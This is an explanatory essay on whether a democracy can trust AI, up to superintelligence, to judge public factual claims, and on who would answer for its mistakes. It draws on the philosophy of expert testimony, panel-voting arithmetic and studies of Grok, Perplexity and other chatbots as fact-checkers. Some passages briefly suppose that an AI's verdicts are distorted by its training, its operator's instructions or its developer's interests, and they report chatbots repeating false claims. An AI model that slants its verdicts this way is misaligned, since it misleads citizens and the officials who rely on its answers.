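# Can a democracy trust superintelligent AI to say what is true, and what accountability would that require?

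## What does the question ask?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to write computer code and letters, and also to check whether something they have read is true. Suppose a post claims that a law requiring voters to show identification cut turnout by two percentage points. A reader can paste the claim into ChatGPT or Claude and get an answer in seconds. That answer is a verdict, meaning an AI system's statement that a factual claim is true, false, misleading or undecided. The system becomes an adviser once a person or institution uses its verdicts to decide what to believe or do.

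Democracies have a particular stake in such verdicts because the people hold political power, mostly by voting for representatives, and they use it badly if they are wrong about what their government has done and what resulted. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 survey by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, uses the term "epistemic impacts" for the effects of AI on citizens' ability to make informed choices. It describes mass-produced misinformation as a danger and automated fact-checking as a possible benefit. It also lists, among the threats to the foundations of democracy, the possibility that AI reduces human accountability. Both concerns apply to a machine that rules on public facts, because it could be right more often than any person and still leave nobody accountable for its mistakes.

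### How far present systems have come

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks, including weighing evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar, describing a system more capable than large organisations of humans. A superintelligent adviser on elections would have to outperform the best scholar of turnout under the first definition and a national statistics office under the second. Researchers do not agree that any existing system meets either definition.

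The distance narrowed in mathematics in late 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the company's model, Claude. Specialists in machine-checked mathematics certified the proof a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

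Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is close. Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang thinks models no longer lack intelligence but still lack know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. His view calls for some caution because he builds such systems for a living. The gaps he concedes are also serious for a fact-checker, since judging a claim about turnout may depend on knowing how a county clerk records a rejected ballot. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the rival company OpenAI, still described superintelligence as something in the future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

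Skill at number theory is a poor guide to how accurately a system judges public claims. Researchers measure that accuracy separately, on present systems, and can only infer how accurate a superintelligence would be.

### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as people rely on a thermometer. Someone who trusts an adviser also expects it to be able to find the right answer and to report honestly what it finds. A doctor who conceals a diagnosis because an insurer pays her to do so has betrayed her patient, while a faulty thermometer has only disappointed its owner.

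For public purposes, it is enough to ask whether an AI's verdict matches what its own analysis of the evidence supports, or whether its training or someone's instructions have distorted it. This doesn't require settling whether a machine can be honest in the way a doctor can. Trusting an AI adviser also means trusting the people who build and run it, because they can distort its verdicts.

The Riemann proof shows that people can rely on a result without trusting its author. Readers had reason to be suspicious, because Alpöge worked for the firm that sells Claude and announced the proof in the week of the firm's stock-market debut, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the checkers didn't need to rely on his honesty. They worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere,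 and dozens of people compiled the files for themselves and got the same result. No such check exists for the claim about turnout, so a citizen who accepts the verdict is relying, knowingly or not, on somebody's honesty as well as the system's skill.

### Facts and decisions

Suppose the verdict is right and the law did cut turnout by two points. In a state with five million eligible voters, that is 100,000 people who would otherwise have voted. Legislators who accept that number can still disagree about whether to repeal the law. One thinks no safeguard against impersonation is worth 100,000 lost votes. Another thinks public confidence in the result is worth that many, and that most of the 100,000 could get a document if they wanted one. The size of the effect still matters to their decision, because either might change sides if it were zero or ten points.

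The Riemann case has the same gap. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, and International Business Times reported that the institute had not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". Checkers took a day to establish that the theorem is true, but the institute has to decide who deserves the money, because no proof checker can settle that.

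A government could accept an AI's judgment on a factual question and still make the policy choice itself. There are good arguments for and against deferring even this much to an adviser that is usually right.

### Who answers for a verdict

Accountability is an actor's duty to explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Applying this definition means specifying who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. A minister, for example, answers to parliament for the running of a department and may lose office over it. If parliament could question ministers but never remove them, they would still have to explain their conduct, but they would have much less reason to care whether parliament accepted their explanations.

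In OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on capability thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. This suggests that the companies would be accountable for the adequacy of their safeguards. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not specify who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. They did not set the first threshold either. The proposal is so far a promise, possibly a sincere one, with no body to enforce it.

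A model is poorly suited to be the party held accountable for its verdicts. It can explain them, and a superintelligent one might do so better than any official, but it has no office to lose and no money to pay damages. If a court orders a correction, people at a company have to make it, and if a regulator forces a model off the market, the company bears the loss. The model's explanation is also another output of the system under examination, so the court must check it just as it would check the original verdict.

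The law can hold companies to account, though they are not people, because fines cost shareholders money and can cost directors their jobs, and those people can change what the company does. Legislators could in principle give an AI system legal personality and a fund to pay its victims. The fund would compensate victims, but it would improve the model only if the loss hurt someone with the power to alter it, so accountability would still depend on the humans in charge. A future system with aims of its own might respond to penalties directly, but that is speculative and assumes that some body could penalise a system more capable than itself.

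The duty therefore has to fall on people and their organisations. The developer can answer for how it trained and tested the model, and for what it told buyers about accuracy. The operator, meaning the company or agency that puts the model in front of users, can answer for the instructions it gave and the sources it connected. An official who acts on the model's verdict answers for that decision. Each has a motive to blame the other two, so their duties need to be settled before anything goes wrong. Alpöge's announcement led to a small case in which a person apologised for a claim and nobody expected the AI, Claude, to do so. Mint reported as fact that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. According to International Business Times, the figure was part of a joke, and Alpöge apologised for it.

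### Five kinds of claim

How much trust a verdict requires depends on how other people can check the claim behind it. Public arguments mix at least five kinds of claims.

A theorem is the easiest kind of claim to check, given the right tools. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran to some 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so that a small core program, the kernel, can verify each step. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities had to establish that the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the files compile, that they prove that exact statement, and that independent checkers accept the proof. Machines did most of this, but human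 experts had to vet the statement. A proof can also be checked without being understood, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands this one. According to *AI #196*, an issue of the commentator Zvi's weekly newsletter, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which is still about 1,500 pages at fifty lines a page.

A forecast such as "Turnout at the next general election will exceed 60 per cent" can't be checked today, but will be easy to check once the votes are counted. It must include a date and a threshold, and preferably a probability. Zvi, in *AI #195*, wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and added, "We also might not." That is a fair statement of uncertainty, but no outcome could show it to be wrong. An adviser that gives an event a 70 per cent chance is not wrong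 just because the event doesn't happen. Only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

For a matter of record, such as the date a legislature passed the identification law, people consult the documents. Secondary accounts easily get such details wrong. Raj dated Alpöge's announcement to 21 November, but the Lean and Mathlib communities date it to the 20th. Finding out when the note went up on his website would settle it. Records can also be incomplete or forged, and they cover only what somebody chose to write down. An electoral roll lists the people entitled to vote, and the copy that officials mark at the polling station shows which of them voted, but neither shows why the others did not.

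That last gap is what makes the turnout claim hard. It is a causal claim, and "cut" compares the turnout that occurred with the turnout that would have occurred without the law, a number nobody can observe. Researchers have to estimate it. Say that turnout in the state rose from 60 to 61 per cent after the law took effect, which looks like no harm at all. In similar states without such a law, turnout rose from 58 to 61. If the first state would otherwise have risen by the same three points, it would have reached 63, and the effect of the law is

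61 − 63 = −2 percentage points.

A critic who picks different comparison states, where turnout rose by only one point, finds no effect. The figures are invented, but the disagreement is typical. Both sides can have accurate records and correct arithmetic and still differ over which states resemble the one in question. The size of the effect also depends on the denominator. If four million of the five million eligible people are registered, 100,000 missing votes are two percentage points of turnout among eligible people and two and a half points among registered people. Readers given only a verdict of "true" can't see any of these choices.

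"The election was fair" combines factual claims with a value judgement. The factual claims include whether polling stations opened on time, whether the count matched the paper ballots, and how many eligible people officials turned away. An AI adviser might get all of these right and still need a standard of fairness, and people who accept the same facts hold different standards. Some ask whether every eligible person could vote without needless obstacles, and others ask whether the rules kept ineligible votes out. A voter identification law may therefore seem unfair to the first group and necessary for fairness to the second. A system that labels the whole sentence "true" or "false" has chosen a standard, perhaps without the user noticing. It could instead judge the factual claims and set out the competing standards.

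### Where the turnout verdict turns up

A citizen faces the question of whether to trust AI when she asks it something on her phone, a few days before voting or during an argument with her brother. Her one conversation has little effect, but a popular system may give the same answer to a great many people. If that answer is wrong, the errors don't cancel out as the scattered mistakes of individuals might.

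On a social media platform, the verdict can affect people who never asked for it. The company that runs the platform might put a "misleading" label under a post about the law, or show the post to fewer users. The post's author then has a grievance against the company, which chose the adviser and decided how to act on its verdicts.

In court the claim is presented as evidence, for instance when a civil rights group sues to strike down the law and its expert witness has used an AI system to analyse the turnout data. The other side can question the expert under oath. It can also question the model, but the model is not under oath and cannot be charged with perjury. The judge needs a narrower finding than the citizen does, about this law and these voters, and has to give reasons for accepting it.

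When a parliamentary committee is considering whether to repeal a law, a researcher might ask an AI system what effect the law has had and put the answer, "cut turnout by two percentage points", in a briefing paper that members skim before a vote. The committee wants to know whether repeal would bring the two points back, so members may read this estimate of a past effect as a forecast. The forecast could be wrong even if the estimate is right, because people who have lost the habit of voting may not return just because the law is gone.

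## When is it reasonable to believe an adviser one cannot check?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study on it. They rely on other people's knowledge for a belief they cannot check themselves, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. A citizen who asks an AI system whether the identification law cut turnout depends on the system in the same way, unless she has the election data and can analyse it. Philosophers worked out much of the case for and against such reliance before chatbots existed, with doctors, physicists and expert witnesses in mind.

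### Relying on someone else's reasons

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) considers a person, A, who has evidence for a claim, and another, B, who has none but has good reason to think that A does. Hardwig argued that B then has a good reason to believe the claim, even if B has not done the research, could never learn to do it and would not understand A's explanation. B's reason is evidence about A's competence and adds nothing to the case for the claim itself. A modern society knows far more than any one person can learn, so Hardwig argued that if people could rationally believe only what they had checked, their beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more.

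Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched it for the 47 events that mattered. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Such a chain of reliance is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, and B needs reason to think that A did the necessary inquiry. An AI system that fetches the electoral records and compares similar states has done some inquiry, but its verdict may read the same as that of a system that did none and repeated a sentence from a campaign website. If the campaign took that sentence from another chatbot, perhaps nobody in the chain looked at the records.

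Hardwig thought lay people have few grounds for rejecting an expert's view. They can raise objections, but the expert must judge whether those objections are any good. They may reject the view if they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying, protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure. These suspicions matter more to a lay person than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. When experts disagree and nobody can say which is best, Hardwig thought a rational lay person should suspend belief or admit that she is choosing on some other basis.

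### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought that lay trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it sound. He considered the hard case of a novice facing two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. A citizen could try all five on an AI adviser, though some would work better than others.

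A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because only experts can assess many of its premises. Goldman thought she could still learn from how a dispute between experts goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a likely explanation is that the first knows more. He warned against reading much into speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. That warning applies to most of what she sees from a language model. The model answers in seconds and in good prose whether or not it has the facts, and it can argue the opposite case just as fluently on request. She learns more from any step she can check herself, such as a cited table of registered voters.

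Agreement among experts is only as good as the way they came to agree. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and argued that a thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's word. He showed this with Bayes' rule, by which a person multiplies her odds on a claim H by how much likelier the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. When experts X and Y both believe H, the multiplier is

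When two advisers, X and Y, both believe a claim H, their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by this factor: [P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]. The first ratio is how many times more likely X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes H.

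If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and the bracket drops out. It also drops out if Y copies X only 40 per cent of the time, so long as he is as likely to copy a falsehood as a truth. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he would sometimes have caught X's mistake. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. There is some room for doubt, since followers who compared several gurus before choosing one give the novice some evidence about him. But two chatbots trained on the same web pages have made no such choice, and their agreement may only reflect their shared training data.

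Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners already accept. He also thought that novices who have verified a few experts can reasonably place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend. Scholars of turnout can appraise an AI system by grading its answers, but the grades apply to the version they tested, and a company can replace that version overnight and keep the name. No human could appraise a superintelligence as an equal, but weaker examiners can still verify some of its results, as the checkers of the Riemann proof did.

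Goldman illustrated how interests can bias experts with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. With an AI system, the financial interest to consider is its developer's. The developer probably gains nothing from a particular answer about turnout in one state, but may gain a great deal from an answer about whether AI needs regulating. Asking a rival company's system about regulation helps little because the rival has the same interest. Goldman thought a bias that runs through a whole field would be the hardest for novices to detect.

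Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence of all. His example was a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only experts can assess it now, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. An adviser who keeps getting such claims right must know something, even if the novice never learns how the adviser does it. Human experts are often hard to test this way because a juror, for example, can't look up a witness's past predictions. AI systems are easier to check because testers can give the same system thousands of claims to assess. So far, they have found that accuracy varies with the kind of claim.

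This method cannot test the turnout claim directly, because no later event will settle it. The novice has to judge the adviser by its record on other claims, such as forecasts and documented facts, and would need experts to judge whether skill at those carries over to causal claims. Lucky guesses are also more likely with yes-or-no questions than when a doctor chooses among thousands of medicines, but a long enough record makes luck an unlikely explanation. Someone guessing at random would get ten in a row right only once in 1,024 attempts, on average.

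Democracies have a further reason to want lay people to be able to judge which experts to trust. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asked how policies based on complicated science can be legitimate when ordinary citizens can't assess the science. She answered that citizens can make a second-order assessment, judging which scientists are trustworthy experts and whether those experts agree, and she developed criteria for this. She argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web can easily apply these criteria to human-caused climate change. Yet surveys showed a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so usable criteria did not ensure that people reached the conclusion the criteria supported.

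An AI adviser could make Anderson's task easier by summarizing what experts have written. A reader can check a claim such as "Most scholars who study identification laws find small effects on turnout" by sampling the scholars' papers. She could then use the system to find the experts and still rely on their judgment. Applying the criteria to the AI itself is much harder, because the experts would have to agree on how reliable a particular version is on a particular kind of claim.

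### Should the verdict replace one's own reasons?

Suppose an adviser with an excellent record contradicts what the citizen already thought. Zagzebski (2012), in *Epistemic Authority*, held that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons for and against the claim, rather than be weighed alongside them. She modelled this thesis, known as preemption, on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On this view, if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. The person still uses her own judgement, because the authority's standing depends on her conscientious judgement that following it will give her beliefs that better survive her own reflection. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski said she aimed to show that belief on authority, including that of the Catholic Church, can be justified even for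 people who value autonomy.

Some arithmetic shows the attraction of preemption. Say that on yes-or-no claims of a certain kind the citizen is right 70 per cent of the time, the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The adviser alone is right in 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 of cases, and the citizen alone in 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. When they disagree, then, the adviser is right with probability

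0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.035) ≈ 0.89.

If she sided with herself in a random quarter of these disagreements, her accuracy would drop from 95 per cent to just under 89. The result doesn't depend much on whether her errors and the adviser's are independent. If they never erred on the same claim, the adviser would still be right in 86 per cent of disagreements (0.30 ÷ 0.35), and that figure rises as their errors overlap more.

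On the same numbers, discarding her own view would make her confidence less accurate. If she ignores it, she should be 95 per cent confident in every verdict the adviser gives. If she takes it into account, she should be 89 per cent confident in the verdict when she disagrees with it and nearly 98 per cent confident when she agrees. Either way she accepts the adviser's answer, unless she has better evidence than the adviser about a particular claim. Suppose the claim concerns a polling station she ran herself, and she is right about such things 99 per cent of the time. If the adviser is still right 95 per cent of the time on these claims, it has only a 16 per cent chance of being right when they disagree.

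It is also implausible that the content of the advice should make no difference. If an adviser told her that the law cut turnout by 70 points in a state where turnout had been 60 per cent, she would know from the numbers alone that this was wrong. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argued that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

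*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to machines. Lange thinks preemption is especially tempting with AI because some systems are so accurate in narrow fields, but he makes three objections to it. First, an adviser that is usually right may still have missed something the user knows, and its record may lead her to assume that it has considered everything. Second, AI systems shape what people see, so a user who defers without reflection may never see the evidence that her adviser is unreliable. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis gives up her grounds for belief without gaining new ones. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt to warn their users. That fits image classifiers better than chatbots, which often hedge, though a hedge is useful only if it appears more often when the chatbot is wrong.

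Lange's alternative is to treat the verdict as one weighty reason among the rest of the user's evidence. She should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit her deference under any of four conditions. For the turnout verdict, they might look like this:

- The claim lies outside the field in which testers have validated the system. Perhaps they tested it on dates and vote counts, and this is a causal claim.
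- Evidence has emerged of systematic bias or recurring errors, for instance that the system overstates the effects of laws one party supports.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. A university's election researchers may have found no effect.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. She may know that her county closed a third of its polling stations in the same year.

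In the polling-station case, the user can give the system the new information and ask again, which Lange allows, or weigh it herself. The rule is closer to preemption than his description suggests, because the user defers when none of the four conditions holds, but she has to keep her own reasons in mind to notice when one does. Lange expects this to help human experts keep their skills, though that depends on whether busy people keep checking.

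He also concludes that few current systems deserve even this conditional deference. To deserve it, a system would need sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot answering questions about an election does not have such a well-defined field.

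A superintelligence might do far better. If an adviser were right 99.9 per cent of the time, the citizen who is right 70 per cent of the time should expect it to be right in 99.8 per cent of their disagreements, and should give her own opinion almost no weight. But testers would have to establish that accuracy first. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the adviser errs less than once in a thousand verdicts, they would need about 3,000 correct verdicts in a row, on a representative sample of claims whose answers they already knew.

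### Can a machine be an authority at all?

Lange's rule assumes that an AI system can be an epistemic authority. Under the definition he takes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, an authority is much better placed than a particular person to reach some goal, such as true beliefs about a subject, and is able and prepared to help that person reach it. A patient's doctor is an authority for her but perhaps not for another doctor. Lange thinks some AI systems meet this definition if authority depends on reliability and does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate.

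Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, disagree. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities of the knower, and argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack. High predictive accuracy doesn't supply this relation, so people have no duty to rely on a system merely because it predicts well. They allow that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

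Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts, though they are responding to a paper by Boisseau rather than the one by Ferrario and his colleagues. They say the comparison was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They think AI is a new kind of case that may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

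This dispute is partly about words, since a system could lack expertise in the virtue theorists' sense and still be the most reliable source available. The rest is about whether such a system could answer unfamiliar questions. Goldman defined an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. If that skill requires understanding, a system without understanding should fail on questions about, for example, a new kind of election law, and testers could look for such failures. A superintelligence would by definition have the skill, whether or not philosophers agreed that it understood.

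The hybrid view is attractive in practice for courts and committees because they would be trusting a scholar of turnout working with an AI system, and the scholar can be questioned and can lose her reputation. But it is unclear how much the human has to contribute. Alpöge did not fully understand his own proof, and a citizen who pastes a claim into her phone contributes far less than he did.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 Virginia Tech thesis, concedes that present AI systems probably lack the intentions that testimony usually requires. It proposes avoiding the disagreement by modelling them as if they were human witnesses. A citizen can then use Goldman's tests without first deciding whether a system has intentions.

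### What several advisers add

Lange's condition about conflicting authorities will come up often, because anyone can put the same claim to five AI systems in a few minutes. Under the modern form of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as their number grows. With five independent advisers who are each 90 per cent accurate, the majority is right 99.1 per cent of the time, because it is wrong only when at least three err on the same claim.

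Now suppose that in half of all cases the five share a single judgement, perhaps because they all learned from the same article. In those cases the panel is only as good as one adviser, so its overall accuracy is

0.5 × 99.1% + 0.5 × 90% ≈ 94.6%.

That is about six times as many errors. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence. If all five always judged independently, about one unanimous verdict in 59,000 would be wrong. With the shared judgements, about 6 per cent are wrong. A four-to-one split can occur only when the advisers judged separately, and then the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In this example, a reader therefore has more reason to trust the panel's verdict when one member dissents than when all five agree.

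In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) considered the theorem from the position of a user who sees the votes but not the truth. They counted a panel as visibly divided when at least two advisers took each side. Even with independent and competent advisers, such splits become almost certain as the panel grows. With twenty advisers who are each 90 per cent accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet the user sees a split in about 61 per cent of cases. If she suspended belief at every split, she would usually decline to follow a majority that is almost never wrong. Lange's condition therefore needs a qualification for large panels, because a few dissenters are not as reliable an authority as the majority they oppose.

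Each adviser's accuracy, p, determines whether adding advisers makes the majority reliable faster than it makes the panel divided. In a large panel, each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly p. The two factors are equal when 4(1 − p) = p, or p = 4/5. Below 80 per cent accuracy, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 14 advisers at 70 per cent accuracy, and with six at 60 per cent. At 80 per cent or above, this never happens. A split and a correct majority can occur together.

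A user can learn more from the margin of a vote than from the fact that the advisers disagree. With 14 advisers who are each 70 per cent accurate, the majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent when the vote is eight to six. Under the model's assumptions, that vote is exactly as reliable as two advisers agreeing with nobody opposed, because the other twelve votes cancel out. A user is therefore right to trust a narrow majority less. Sasahara and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how people actually react to such votes.

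Asking one system the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking a panel. The answers may be statistically independent, but they all come from one model and share its blind spots. If the model gets a particular claim right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 15 answers is right only 21 per cent of the time. The user can't detect this from the votes, because a model that was right 60 per cent of the time would produce the same split. Even a system that is highly accurate on average may have many claims on which taking the majority of repeated answers makes an error more likely.

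Different systems can share blind spots too, since their developers often use overlapping training data. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions, though the range also reflects the number of answer choices. They propose comparing a real panel's disagreement with the level expected from independent advisers. In the five-adviser example, at least one adviser would dissent on 41 per cent of claims if all judged independently, but on only 20 per cent if they shared a judgement half the time. Easy questions also reduce dissent, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty and for differences in accuracy. A citizen with one question can't make this comparison, but a company or agency that collects verdicts from several systems can, provided it records the individual votes before merging them.

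## How accurate are AI verdicts on public claims today?

Testers grade an AI system against a reference standard, a set of answers they take as correct. For public claims, they have mostly used the verdicts of professional fact-checkers or the ratings of volunteers. A score shows how often the system agrees with those people, which is close to how often it is right only if those people are nearly always right. Forecasts are an exception, because testers can check them against what happens.

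### Asking Grok and Perplexity

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, a reader who doubts a post about the identification law can reply "@grok is this true?" Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, then posts an answer, typically in about a minute. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, people sent Grok that question more than any other message in its first six months on the site. Musk also controls X and could influence Grok's answers, but the exchanges are public, so outsiders can study them.

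Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, first counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that users sent on X to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI system, between February and September 2025. These were 7.6 per cent of everything people asked the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the three researchers and two new co-authors revised the count to 1,555,275 in September 2026 and retitled the paper *Fact-checking using AI*. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who asked.

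For the revised paper, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3, then the current model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time, a gap of 1.4 points. The gap was 9.5 points in the first version of the paper, which used 100 posts and found 54.5 per cent agreement for Grok, 57.7 for Perplexity and 64.0 among the fact-checkers. With 188 posts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, which is too wide to show whether Grok matches fact-checkers or falls a little short of them. The first version also found that the Grok models that programmers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

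Many of the disagreements are matters of degree, such as whether an accurate post that leaves out something important counts as true, so they don't show that Grok is wrong 42 per cent of the time. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, but one called a post true and the other called it false in just 13.6 per cent of cases. When Wack and Warren gave Perplexity another chance to rate posts that Grok had flatly called true or false, it agreed with Grok on about 82 per cent of those it could resolve.

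Users often get little evidence with an AI verdict. Wack and Warren found that 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. People seem to believe the answers anyway. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones have in other studies. Participants who knew a fact-check came from Grok responded differently depending on their party, but this did not happen with Perplexity.

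The questions people ask on X also show what they doubt. Of 19,042 posts from early 2026 on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent true. Professional fact-checkers, who choose their own targets, rated only 8 per cent of some 116,000 claims true. If Grok is roughly right, about half of a public fact-checker's job is to reassure people that accurate posts are accurate. The archives that researchers use for testing contain few such posts.

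### False claims in the news

In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 28 per cent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Results looked better by August. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, and NPR reported in the headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The models may have improved, but the questions were different, and some of the stories had been circulating since December, which gave human fact-checkers months to publish corrections for the chatbots to find.

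Both tests consisted entirely of falsehoods. A chatbot that answered "false" to every question would get full marks on either, but it would be wrong about half the posts people ask about on X. A useful test also needs true claims, preferably ones that sound doubtful.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 15 models and more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. As Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* explains, each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels the journalists had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". This is harder than saying true or false, and partly tests whether a model has learned PolitiFact's habits. A model that picks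 "False" where the journalists picked "Pants on Fire" has hardly misled anyone. Searching the web improved the models' results moderately, while evidence the researchers had curated improved them a great deal, so the models could often use good evidence but were bad at finding it.

Good evidence is hardest to find in the first hours of a war or disaster, when the web may hold little besides the rumour itself. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented this problem in June 2025, when users asked Grok about posts while many AI-generated videos of fake strikes and old pictures from other wars were circulating. A larger war began on 28 February 2026 with an American and Israeli attack on Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content about this war was far more plentiful and spread much further than in earlier conflicts.

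In 2026, the British charity Full Fact tested whether its fact-checks improve chatbots' answers. It asked chatbots about false stories before and after publishing articles that debunked them. After it published an article on some AI-generated images of the Earth, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models still answered incorrectly. When asked about a story involving London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, a chatbot linked to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks, so citizens still have to open the links under an answer to check its sources.

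The best models also disagree about claims from ordinary users. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz asked five of them to judge 1,000 claims that people had submitted to its platform, and the five did not all agree on 63 per cent of the claims. Lenz has a commercial reason to show that one chatbot is not enough, and some of the disagreements may again be matters of degree. But when two models contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

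### How Community Notes decides what to show

X has a second fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which volunteers do the judging. A contributor writes a short note about a post, classifies the post as potentially misleading or not misleading, and usually cites sources. Other contributors then rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X chooses which notes to show by bridging, which means ranking them by the approval of people who usually disagree with one another. If it showed the notes with the highest average ratings instead, the larger political camp could decide what everybody sees.

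An algorithm does this by fitting a model to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

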